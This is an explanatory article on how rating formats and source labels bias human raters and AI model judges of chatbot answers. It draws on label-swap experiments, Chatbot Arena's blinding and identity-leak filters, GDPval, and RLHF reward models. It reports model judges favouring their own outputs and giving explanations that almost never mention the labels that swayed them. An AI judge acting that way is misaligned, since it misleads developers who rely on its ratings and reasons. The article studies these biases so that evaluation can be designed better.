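# Hiding the source and comparing answers: how rating format changes judgments of AI outputs

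## What raters are told and what they are asked

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer most questions in free text, which can rarely be checked against an answer key. Developers and researchers who want to know how good the answers are therefore ask a person (a *human rater*) or a language model (a *model judge*) to judge them. A model judge works from a prompt that contains the answers and the criteria. Whoever sets up the task chooses the rating protocol, which specifies what the rater sees and what the rater must return.

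Some ratings are used to rank models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type in any question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site's operators turn the votes into a ranking that model developers widely cite.

Developers use other ratings to train language models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how well people would rate an answer.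 Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that score higher. A reward model can also be used as a filter. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, sampled several answers to each instruction and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

The reward model is trained to predict ratings, so it rewards truth only as far as raters do. If raters prefer long answers, the reward model gives long answers higher scores, and the next round of training makes the language model's answers longer. Lambert (2025) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that biases in the ratings pass easily into the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues said they had trained InstructGPT to match the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors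 and themselves, rather than any broader notion of human values. When a model judge supplies the ratings, its biases can be passed on in the same way.

So it matters a good deal why raters approve of an answer. It may be better or only sound better, and a protocol that doesn't separate the two will reward both. Two answers to the question of why an aircraft wing produces lift illustrate the difference.

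Answer A is correct, hedged and two sentences long: "Roughly speaking, the wing pushes air downward, and the air pushes the wing up in return. The pressure above the wing is lower than the pressure below, though a full account of why takes more work."

Answer B gives a wrong explanation of lift that many people will remember from school, in four paragraphs without a single "roughly". According to B, the upper surface of the wing is longer because it curves more, and air that parts at the front edge must meet again at the back edge at the same moment, so the air above has to travel faster, and faster air has lower pressure. But no law of physics requires the two streams to arrive together, and over a wing that is producing lift the upper stream reaches the back edge first. B is awkward to mark because parts of it are true. The air above does move faster and the pressure there is lower, but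 B gives a false reason for the faster flow.

Several biases could lead a rater to prefer B. A source label is any statement to the rater, true or false, about who or what wrote an answer. *Source bias* is the change in a judgment that the label alone causes when the text stays the same. It is called brand bias when the label names a company or a model. *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, first or second, left or right. *Length bias* is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content earns. Length is not itself a fault, and a rater would have been right to prefer B's four paragraphs if they had been correct. A *distractor feature* is a property, such as a confident tone, that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but may still sway the rater.

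### Four ways to rate the wing answers

The designer of a protocol has to decide whether to show raters the source of an answer and what to ask them for. A rating is *source-blind* when the rater does not learn whether a human or a model wrote the answer, or which model. In *absolute scoring* the rater gives one answer a number on a fixed scale. Bansal and colleagues, for example, asked for a number from 1 to 7 and told their raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. In *pairwise comparison* the rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. Lambert considers the choice between scores and comparisons the largest decision in collecting such data, and reports that developers commonly train on comparisons.

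Raters may or may not be told the source, and they may rate each answer on its own or compare two answers, which makes four cases. In the wing example, suppose a famous company's newest model wrote B and a small model the rater has never heard of wrote A.

| | One answer scored | Two answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| **Source shown** | The rater reads B under the company's name and gives it a number from 1 to 7. | The rater reads A and B, each under the name of its model, and picks one. |
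| **Source hidden** | The rater reads B with no name attached and gives it a number from 1 to 7. | The rater reads A and B with no names attached and picks one. |

A rater who scores B alone, under the company's name, has little to judge it by. If they last studied the subject at school, they will probably recognise the explanation, and the name gives them another reason to believe it, so they give it a 6. Another rater gets A, under an unfamiliar name, finds it thin and gives it a 4. The designer cannot tell how much of the two-point gap came from the names, or whether the second rater is simply stricter. The name could also lower B's score if the rater distrusts the company, and that would be source bias too. Everyday products collect ratings under similar conditions. The thumbs-up button that Lambert describes collects a verdict on one answer, usually from a user who knows whose chatbot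 it is.

Hiding the name removes that influence but leaves the others. B is as long and as confident as before, and nothing on the page contradicts it. Hiding the name also removes a useful clue, since a rater who cannot check the physics might reasonably give more credit to an aeronautical engineer than to an anonymous paragraph. Whether the loss is worth it depends on how the ratings will be used. If they are used to rank models, a score influenced by a model's reputation is not independent evidence for that reputation. If they are used to train a reward model, which typically scores the text without the label, any credit that raters gave to the company's name gets attached to the wording that appeared under it.

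Showing a rater both answers is useful because it reveals where they conflict. B's explanation depends on two streams of air meeting again and A's does not, so a careful rater may look up whether the streams do meet. But if the companies' names are visible, a rater who cannot decide which explanation to believe can pick the better-known company, and the vote then records a preference between companies.

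When the names are hidden, as they are in Chatbot Arena until the rater votes, the rater has only the two texts to judge. The rater can still notice that the answers disagree, but can also notice every superficial difference between them. A rater who saw only A might not have marked it down for being short. Next to B's four paragraphs, A looks like it took less effort, and its "roughly speaking" makes B's certainty more noticeable. Because one answer has to come first, the comparison is also open to position bias, which cannot arise when the rater sees a single answer.

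Comparison also discards information. A vote for B does not show whether the rater found it slightly or much better, or whether either answer was any good. Lambert points out that the winning answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If A were replaced with another wrong answer, such as that a wing floats on air as a boat floats on water, one of the two wrong answers would still win. With separate scores, the designer could have seen that both were rated low. Some comparison formats partly address these problems. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button, and some developers use scales on which the rater can mark one answer as much better or only a little better, although they often reduce the result to a plain win or loss before training.

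In *side-by-side scoring*, a mixed format, raters see the two answers together and score each one separately. A rater might give A a 5 and B a 6, or give both a 2. The scores record both the size of the gap and the overall level, and the rater can still see where the answers disagree. But the rater scores A with B next to it, so A's score is no longer a judgment of A alone, and the order of the answers on the page can matter much as it does in a comparison.

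The same cases exist for a model judge. The designer can include the sources' names in the prompt, which usually presents the two answers one after the other. A name or a confident tone may not affect a model judge as it affects a person, so this has to be tested on models rather than inferred from evidence about people.

### Where comparison came from

Psychologists were asking people to compare things long before there were chatbots to rate. In 1927 a psychologist at the University of Chicago, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. He began from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same judge, looking at the same two samples on different occasions, may reverse the verdict, because the impression that each sample makes fluctuates around a usual value. Thurstone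 used this inconsistency as a ruler. If the judge prefers one sample almost every time, the usual values lie far apart, and if the judge prefers it half the time, they coincide. In full, the law reads:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much impressions of each sample fluctuate. The term x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favour of the first sample, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. In the simplest version, the fluctuations are equal in size and r is zero. A sample preferred 75 per cent of the time is then about 0.95 units above the other, where one unit is the standard deviation of impressions of a single sample.

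Thurstone's remarks on r bear on the choice between scores and comparisons. He noted that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples. If the mood raises both equally, the difference between them stays the same, but a score for either one would be too high. He also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a sample that seems unusually good makes the other look worse. He thought this effect was slight for things as complicated as handwriting.

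For groups of judges, he also assumed that their impressions of a sample would be normally distributed. He thought this was safe if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the sample. A panel in which some raters admire a confident tone and others distrust it could break that assumption. If all the raters admired it, the assumption would hold, but the resulting scale, though consistent, would measure the wrong quality.

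AI researchers commonly analyze paired comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assigns each item a single strength, and the strengths of two items determine the probability that one beats the other. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest to the testing of tastes and smells, where no natural measuring scale exists and people judge more easily with only a few samples at a time. In one early example, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on different diets. Bradley acknowledged that Ernst Zermelo seems to have developed the model first, in 1929, for chess players. When the model failed to fit, Bradley often found that one item had some characteristic the others lacked, and that the judges were possibly reacting to it.

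Comparisons came into modern AI training through work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviours, such as a backflip, that a person can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call a tie or say they were unable to compare the clips. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, and trained the system to maximise the predicted reward. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains.

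Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models, asking people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries of a text. They had tried absolute scores early on, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. They also suspected that some raters quickly judged a summary's accuracy by checking whether it copied sentences from the article. Training on such judgments rewards the model for copying. InstructGPT also asked people to compare outputs in 2022. Chatbot Arena's operators asked visitors to compare answers because there were too many visitors to get them all to apply a marking scheme consistently.

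In the 2017 experiments, both clips came from the same system in training, so raters had no source to favour. But many people who rate chatbots from rival companies have heard of the companies and may have a favourite.

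## What happens when raters know who wrote the answer

When a famous company's model gets higher marks under its own name, the name may have impressed the raters, or the answers may simply be better. To tell these apart, a researcher has to keep the texts fixed and change only the labels. The usual design has three conditions. One group of raters compares two texts without labels, a second group sees the same texts with true labels, and a third sees them with the labels swapped. If a person wrote one text and an AI model wrote the other, then

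source bias = (share choosing the AI text under swapped labels) − (share choosing it under true labels)

The AI text is identical in both conditions, so its quality cancels out in the subtraction. A result of zero means the labels made no difference overall, and a positive result means raters favoured whichever text carried the human label. The group without labels isn't part of the formula, but it shows which text raters prefer from the words alone. The design can't show whether raters are rewarding the human label or penalising the AI one, because the two labels are always swapped together.

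In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran this experiment on people and model judges. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each judged five pairs, picking the passage that better matched the named style, and thirteen models did the same task. The true labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Each person saw only one condition, and people in the unlabelled condition saw no mention of AI, so they had little reason to guess the experiment's purpose.

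The percentages show how often each group chose GPT-4's passage:

| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Source bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| **Model judges** | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, but true labels eliminated that preference. The model judges had no preference without labels. With labels, they chose GPT-4's passages less than a third of the time when the passages were correctly labeled and nearly two thirds of the time when they were attributed to Queneau. All thirteen models showed a larger bias than the people did as a group.

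The labels were unequal, because Queneau is a celebrated author and "written" sounds better than "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment with the model judges, first using the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", then the plainer "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias was of comparable size both times. They did not repeat the experiment with people, so some of the 13.7 points may still be due to Queneau's name.

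GPT-4's writing might also have been a special case. In a second study, fourteen models each wrote all thirty styles, and each model then judged the work of all fourteen, including its own, against Queneau's. The models chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, a bias of 25.8 points. The bias varied widely across combinations of judge and writer. It was 70 points for one combination and −6.7, slightly in the opposite direction, for another.

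The model judges also had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the labels. Wright's translation of the Cockney exercise uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's mostly adds slang to standard English. With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 judgments, and one praised Wright's commitment to the accent. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and another model found Wright's spelling "nearly incomprehensible". Across the second study, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of judgments in which the same model was given the same two texts under opposite labels, and the model changed its choice in about a third of them. When a model cited rule-following both times, it did so in favor of a different text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for clarity. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so these figures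 may reveal little about how they chose.

### Human and AI labels on other kinds of text

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) used the same three conditions with people only and found a label bias as large as the one Haverals and Martin found in models. They recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 16,200 judgments on three kinds of writing. When comparing encyclopedia passages with AI rephrasings, raters chose the human text 48.8% of the time without labels, 64.8% with true labels and 31.6% with swapped labels. The bias, measured as the difference between the true-label and swapped-label figures, was about 33 points for these passages, about 37 for news summaries and about 32 for persuasive paragraphs.

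The two experiments differed in their raters, their texts and the wording of their labels, and any of these could explain why the labels shifted one group's judgments more than twice as much as the other's. A worker paid 42 cents to say which of two similar paragraphs reads better may use the label to decide quickly. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on spotting fallacies in arguments, found that source labels swayed people more than they swayed models, the opposite of what Haverals and Martin found.

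Labels sometimes have little effect on ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average score of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance. But with around 250 readers split across the three conditions, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point.

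The wing answers are a matter of fact rather than literary taste, and the closest experiment on factual questions is *The Silent Judge* (2025). Model judges chose between two answers to questions from ELI5, a collection taken from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations. The experimenters labelled the answers by source and then swapped the labels, as Haverals and Martin did. When the judge was GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, an answer labelled "human" gained 4 percentage points if its rival was labelled "LLM" (large language model) and 7 points if its rival was labelled "unknown". With creative writing, the gain for "human" over "unknown" was 14 points. The label "expert" had a larger effect on the factual answers, with a gain of 18 points over "unknown". *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges almost never mentioned the labels when they gave their reasons,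 so an audit based on their explanations would reveal almost none of the bias.

AI labels have more limited effects on how people respond to factual text or advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, yet rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In that experiment, ratings of the advice's quality alone would have shown no bias. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt attached an AI label to a news article about a proposed policy. Readers thought the labelled article less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but their support for it did not change.

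### Company names

The label "AI" applies to every model from every company. Developers who rank their models against rivals' care more about whether a particular name changes the result, and most of the evidence on that comes from AI models acting as judges.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post on ten titles. The models then judged all thirty posts with no names, with the true names and with two different sets of shuffled names. Posts were judged more favorably under the name Claude and less favorably under the name Gemini, regardless of which model wrote them. Claude picked its own posts as the best 60% of the time under their true name, but about 18% of the time under the name Gemini. Gemini also judged posts under its own name unfavorably,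 voting for its own posts only 11% of the time with true labels.

When Claude votes for a post labelled Claude, it may be favouring itself or it may have learned from its training data that Claude writes well, and these results don't separate the two. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. The models weren't judging writing, so these figures show only a leaning that could affect a labelled rating.

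In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the company names to isolate the first cause. They also removed the prose, so that no model could be recognized by its style. Instead of writing, each of ten models chose twenty story ingredients from a list of two hundred ready-made sentences. The models then scored the sets, one at a time, from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers matched sets that a judge had scored almost equally without labels, and showed them again as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average. It made practically no difference whether the label was true, as sets with that label averaged 4.92 when the judge had chosen them and 4.91 when another model had.

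Most of the judges both marked up what they took to be their own work and marked down what they took to be another model's, though some did only one of these. The researchers repeated the test on written research proposals and found a smaller effect, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. There the "own" label slightly lowered the scores for feasibility, so a label doesn't have to push every criterion in the same direction. (Without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own sets disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences in quality and strictness.)

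A model judge may favour its own work when the prompt identifies it, and may also treat some companies' names as a mark of quality. These biases can conflict. Chae and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the judges that favoured sets labelled as their own, while the earlier Gemini in the blog-post experiment gave lower scores to posts that carried Gemini's name. The prompt can also determine which company a judge treats as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the safety of a medical chatbot powered by Gemini. The model's average rating was 3.96 when told that it was Gemini and 3.72 when told that it was Claude.

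We can't assume these results from model judges apply to people without testing. Unlike a model judge, a human rater may subscribe to some of these products or have had bad experiences with them, and the effect of a company's name probably depends on which products the rater has had trouble with.

### Whether comparing answers weakens the label

Putting answers side by side does not by itself remove source bias. Raters in both Haverals and Martin's experiment and Zhu's compared two complete texts, and the labels still shifted their choices by 14 to 37 points.

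Comparing answers side by side could still reduce the bias that comes from knowing the source, and a well-known hiring experiment gives some reason to think so. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, working paper 2012, journal version 2016), 554 people played employers. Other participants, the "employees", had already done two rounds of either simple sums or word puzzles. Each employer learned an employee's gender and first-round score, and could hire that employee or take a random one from the pool. Employers then earned a dollar for every correct answer their hire had given in the second round. The pool averaged 10 in the first round, and the candidates on offer had scored either 10 or 9. Some employers saw one candidate, and others saw a man and a woman together.

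First-round scores predicted second-round performance, but gender did not. Employers who saw one candidate still relied on the stereotype that men are better at arithmetic. In the arithmetic task, 65% of those shown a man who had scored 9 hired him, while 44% of those shown a woman who had scored 10 hired her. When employers saw these two together, 57% chose the woman and 3% the man. Over both tasks, the share who hired a below-average candidate fell from about 51% to about 8%. Some drop would be expected even if employers chose at random, because those with two candidates had three options rather than two, but that would only lower the chance of picking any given option from a half to a third.

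Bohnet and colleagues suggest that people may think more carefully when they compare candidates, or that a second candidate may give them information that corrects the stereotype. Other researchers stress that some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. The paper also cites an experiment, published by Nowlis and Simonson in 1997, that is closer to the case of a chatbot with a famous name. People who evaluated consumer products one at a time gave more weight to the brand, relative to features and price, than people who evaluated them together.

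How much of this applies to rating answers depends on what the rater can see. Bohnet's employers had a number for each candidate, on a common scale, that measured exactly what would earn the employers money. A person who reads the two wing answers has no such number and can still rely on the company's name. The hiring experiment was also designed so that gender carried no information about performance, which may not be true of a model's name. It can't show that comparing works as well as hiding the label, because no employers compared candidates without knowing their gender.

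One of Queneau's exercises, the lipogram, comes closer to the hiring experiment because it has a rule that anyone can check. The text must not contain the letter "e". Wright's version contains none, and GPT-4's contains nine. People chose GPT-4's version in 12 of 31 judgments when it was labeled correctly and in 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human. The false label didn't help it, but with so few judgments the drop may be due to chance. Model judges chose it more often under the human label, in 23 of 36 judgments compared with 11 of 38 under the true label. GPT-4o Mini, one of the judges that preferred GPT-4's version, wrongly described it as leaving out the letter "e" throughout. These models did not count the letters, so a clear criterion seems to protect raters from a label only if they apply it.

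A direct test of whether comparison helps would vary both the source labels and the rating format while keeping the texts and raters the same. The blog-post experiment did this with model judges. Saraf and colleagues asked the judges to vote for the best of the three posts on each title and to score every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. Changing the labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the scores by no more than 12, which at first sight counts against comparison. The researchers concluded that an overall vote is more vulnerable to labels than a detailed score.

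Scores may be less prone to source bias than votes, but the two effects are not measured in the same units. Suppose two posts are nearly equal, and a famous name adds 0.2 points to whichever one carries it. On a ten-point scale, that is a shift of 2 per cent. If the gap between the posts was smaller than 0.2 points, swapping the names changes the winner every time, and the vote shifts by 100 percentage points. The same bias can therefore look small in scores and large in votes. A fair comparison would convert the scores into votes by counting how often each post scored highest, then check whether the names changed those implied votes less than the real ones. The experiment also had only ten titles, and its scores covered three separate qualities while its votes were for the best post overall. Chae and colleagues found that labels also influenced judges who scored one item at a time, so absolute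 scoring does not eliminate source bias.

### When the source is evidence

Knowing who wrote an answer may bias raters, but it can also help them: a rater who can't follow the physics of a wing has better reason to trust an explanation if an aeronautical engineer wrote it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point more exact:

odds that the answer is right = odds for this source × (probability of what the rater noticed if the answer is right ÷ probability of it if the answer is wrong)

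Suppose that engineers get such questions right nine times in ten, odds of 9 to 1, and that anonymous paragraphs are right half the time, odds of 1 to 1. A rater who doesn't understand the physics finds no evidence for or against the answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1. That rater should be 90% confident in the engineer's answer and 50% confident in the anonymous one, and hiding the source removes the only information they had. Another rater looks up whether the two streams of air meet again behind the wing, and finds evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right. That rater's confidence should fall to about 8% for the engineer's answer and about 1% for the anonymous one, so the source still matters, but much less. Blinding therefore removes the most useful information when raters are least able to check what they read.

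The argument depends on knowing a source's track record, and labels often convey little of it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) draws on research in psychology and automation to argue that reliance on a partner should follow accumulated evidence about that partner. The label "AI" provides very little such evidence, because it covers both excellent and terrible models. A model's name is more informative, but less than one might expect. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians scored each of four chatbots' answers to 222 questions. Claude averaged 4.02 out of 5, Gemini 3.81, GPT-4o 3.75 and Meta's Llama 3.38. Only Llama differed significantly from the others. Scores also varied widely within each chatbot, with a standard deviation of about one point. If the scores followed a normal curve, a random answer from Claude would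 beat a random answer from Llama about two times in three, and would beat a random answer from GPT-4o about 57 times in 100. A rater who went by the name alone would do better than chance but would still be wrong very often. Track records also go out of date, since companies replace their models every few months and keep the name.

Even a source's good record is evidence about some questions and irrelevant to others. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style. Raters could judge this from the text alone. They could check whether a lipogram avoided the letter "e", for example, even if the label named Queneau as its author. A shift caused by the label is hard to defend in that task. The readers of Wang's news article had to judge its accuracy, which they could not tell from the text. If they believed that AI-written news contains more errors, it was reasonable to mark it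 down. The swapped-label design would count both shifts as source bias, because it measures how much a label changes people's judgments but not whether the change is justified. People also sometimes apply a label to the wrong thing. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an experiment on misinformation, participants were less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying image carried an AI label, although the label only described how the image was made.

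Developers who compare models or train a reward model want a judgment of the text, so they should hide the source from raters. A prediction of whether an answer is reliable enough to act on should include the model's track record, but the rater doesn't have to be the one who adds it. The designer of the protocol knows who wrote each answer, and can collect source-blind ratings first and then combine them with each model's record, giving the record as much weight as the evidence supports. A rater who sees the name combines the two privately, with an unknown weight, and nobody can undo it later. People who have no designer to do this for them, such as a patient deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice, do need the name.

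In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people who saw labels took about 90 seconds to decide, compared with about 116 seconds for people who didn't. They seem to have used the labels more as a shortcut than as a reason to check. Labels could plausibly still help experts who have enough time, for instance by prompting them to check an AI's references.

Labeling a source "unknown" can itself affect how raters judge an answer. The model judges in *The Silent Judge* ranked answers from an unknown source below those from a language model, and participants in *Label Over Logic?* put comments with no disclosed source last when they ranked the types of source they preferred. Leaving the labels off both answers, as Haverals and Martin did by calling them A and B, is safer than marking one as anonymous. Raters may still guess the source for themselves. Some participants in *Label Over Logic?* who had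 read that a person wrote the comments suspected an AI because the writing seemed too polished, and some who had read that an AI wrote them took the typos for a sign of a human.

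## Whether raters can still guess the source

Raters can still guess the source when the names are hidden, because the texts themselves are unchanged. The most obvious clue is a chatbot mentioning its own name or its maker's. Regular users also learn a model's habits, such as how it opens a reply, how much bold type it uses and how long it goes on. On a live website, the delay before an answer can be a clue, because some models work through a problem for a while before they reply. If one of the writers is a person, typos and unfinished formatting suggest which text is theirs.

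A designer can remove some of these cues fairly easily by deleting names, waiting to show the answers until both are ready, or asking every model for plain text of the same length. The wording is harder to disguise.

### How well style identifies a model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how much the wording gives away. They put the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the rest. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, where random guessing would have managed 20%. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

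| What the classifier saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by a filler | 73.1% |
| Answers that another model had paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Answers that another model had translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers that another model had summarised | 58.1% |

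Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify the model. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "based on" and "according to". Restricting the format also did little to hide the source. In a test on four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with a prompt for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% with a prompt for plain text. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), which looks for similar signatures in systems that handle images, cites other work in which a model's style survived paraphrase or translation.

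The figure for paraphrased answers shows only that a program can learn, from thousands of examples, how paraphrases of different models' answers differ. A person who recognises ChatGPT by its "certainly" may well fail to do so once another model has rewritten the text. Models from the same family are also harder to tell apart. The classifier was right 59.8% of the time with four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% by chance.

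In 2025, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on one article, while people who rarely used them did about as well as chance. The raters who know most about AI may therefore be the hardest to blind, though a study designer might otherwise prefer them. The result doesn't show that they could tell which of several models wrote a text, which is a harder task.

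Raters can also be confident about the wrong source. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and had the classifier assign Grok's answers to the remaining models, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Someone who has only used ChatGPT might make the same mistake. A wrong guess can still bias the rating, since false labels changed raters' choices in the label-swapping experiments.

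### Arena's anonymous battles

Arena, the website that began as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, is the largest public attempt to hide the source from human raters. A vote there goes through four steps:

1. A visitor types a prompt and the site draws two models. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), at least one must be publicly available. The other may be an unreleased model that a company is testing under an anonymous label.
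2. The site shows both answers without names. A visitor who can't decide may continue the conversation with the same pair.
3. The visitor votes for one of the answers.
4. The site reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that visitors cast before the models' names appear count towards the rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare side by side, but those votes don't count.

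Visitors can get around the first three steps by asking a model its name, so the operators discard some votes afterwards. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues described a keyword filter that removed conversations that named models or companies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a stronger filter from July 2025, which uses a language model to find prompts that try to extract a model's identity. Arena drops those conversations and others associated with them. The filter labelled fewer than 4% of votes as leaks. Arena began to apply it more consistently in January 2026.

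That figure counts only the visitors who asked. If a visitor recognises a model from its opening sentence, nothing in the conversation shows it, so this kind of filter can't find the vote. Some people may also favour a recognisable model on purpose, out of loyalty or because they have a stake in its rank. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, which should help against crude attempts to do this. It also corrects scores for the average effect of length and formatting, but this doesn't stop visitors from recognising a model.

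Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November 2026, covering 427 models, compared with about 240,000 votes and 50 models in January 2024. For the whole platform, which also covers images, video and other tasks, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. The figures are the company's own. This many votes reduces random error, but if a tenth of visitors recognise a favourite model and vote for it, about a tenth of the votes will still reflect that preference.

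A change in May 2026 gives some idea of how a known source can leak into an anonymous vote. Arena had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to a model of their choice, into battles between two randomly drawn models. The visitor doesn't know who wrote the two new answers but does know who wrote the conversation so far. Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model in the earlier turns. It added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to absorb the advantage. In outline:

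log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × d

Here d is 1 if only A comes from the company in the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure estimates c from the votes.

The correction is sensible, but the cause of the advantage is unclear. Visitors may recognise and like the company's style, which would explain why they chose that model. They may prefer an answer that matches the tone of the conversation so far. Or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began, in which case the correction removes some real difference in quality along with the bias.

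### Professionals comparing work in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, uses a much smaller and more expensive procedure. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. AI models produced their own versions from the same request and reference files. Another professional from the same occupation read the request and judged, from unlabelled versions, whether the AI's work was better than, as good as or worse than the human's. A model's main result is the share of tasks on which its work was judged at least as good as the human's.

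Blinding is harder to maintain here than on Arena, because a grader who suspects a source has only two broad possibilities to consider, a colleague or a machine, and a whole slide deck offers more clues than a few paragraphs. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A grader who has used these products could learn to recognise a polished layout as Claude's. The graders also have a personal interest in the answer, because they are judging whether a machine can do their job. That might make them harsher on work they think is an AI's, or more generous if they are enthusiastic about AI, and the overall result doesn't show which.

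Removing the layout from a slide deck would improve the blinding but spoil the test, because the deck's look is part of what a client pays for. Graders should take it into account even though it may reveal the source. The same is true of clarity or good structure in a chatbot's answer. A study's designer can remove a clue without harming the test only when the clue is unrelated to the quality being judged, as with a file name or the delay before a reply.

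### Model judges and their own writing

Model judges have a version of this problem that people mostly don't, because one of the two texts may be their own. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than the output deserves. A judge that picks its own answer 70% of the time may be biased, or it may just write better answers than its rivals. To separate the two, a researcher needs a second opinion on the same answers:

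self-preference = (judge's win rate according to itself) − (its win rate according to other raters)

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments of their own answers with other models' judgments of them. Ten models answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a set of difficult chatbot questions, and each then judged pairs of answers from all ten. GLM-4-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, won 18% of its comparisons according to the other judges and 34% according to itself. GPT-4o favored itself less than the other judges did, giving itself 26% of wins where they gave it 42%. The paper gives these gaps as +90% and −38%, which are relative changes; both gaps are 16 percentage points.

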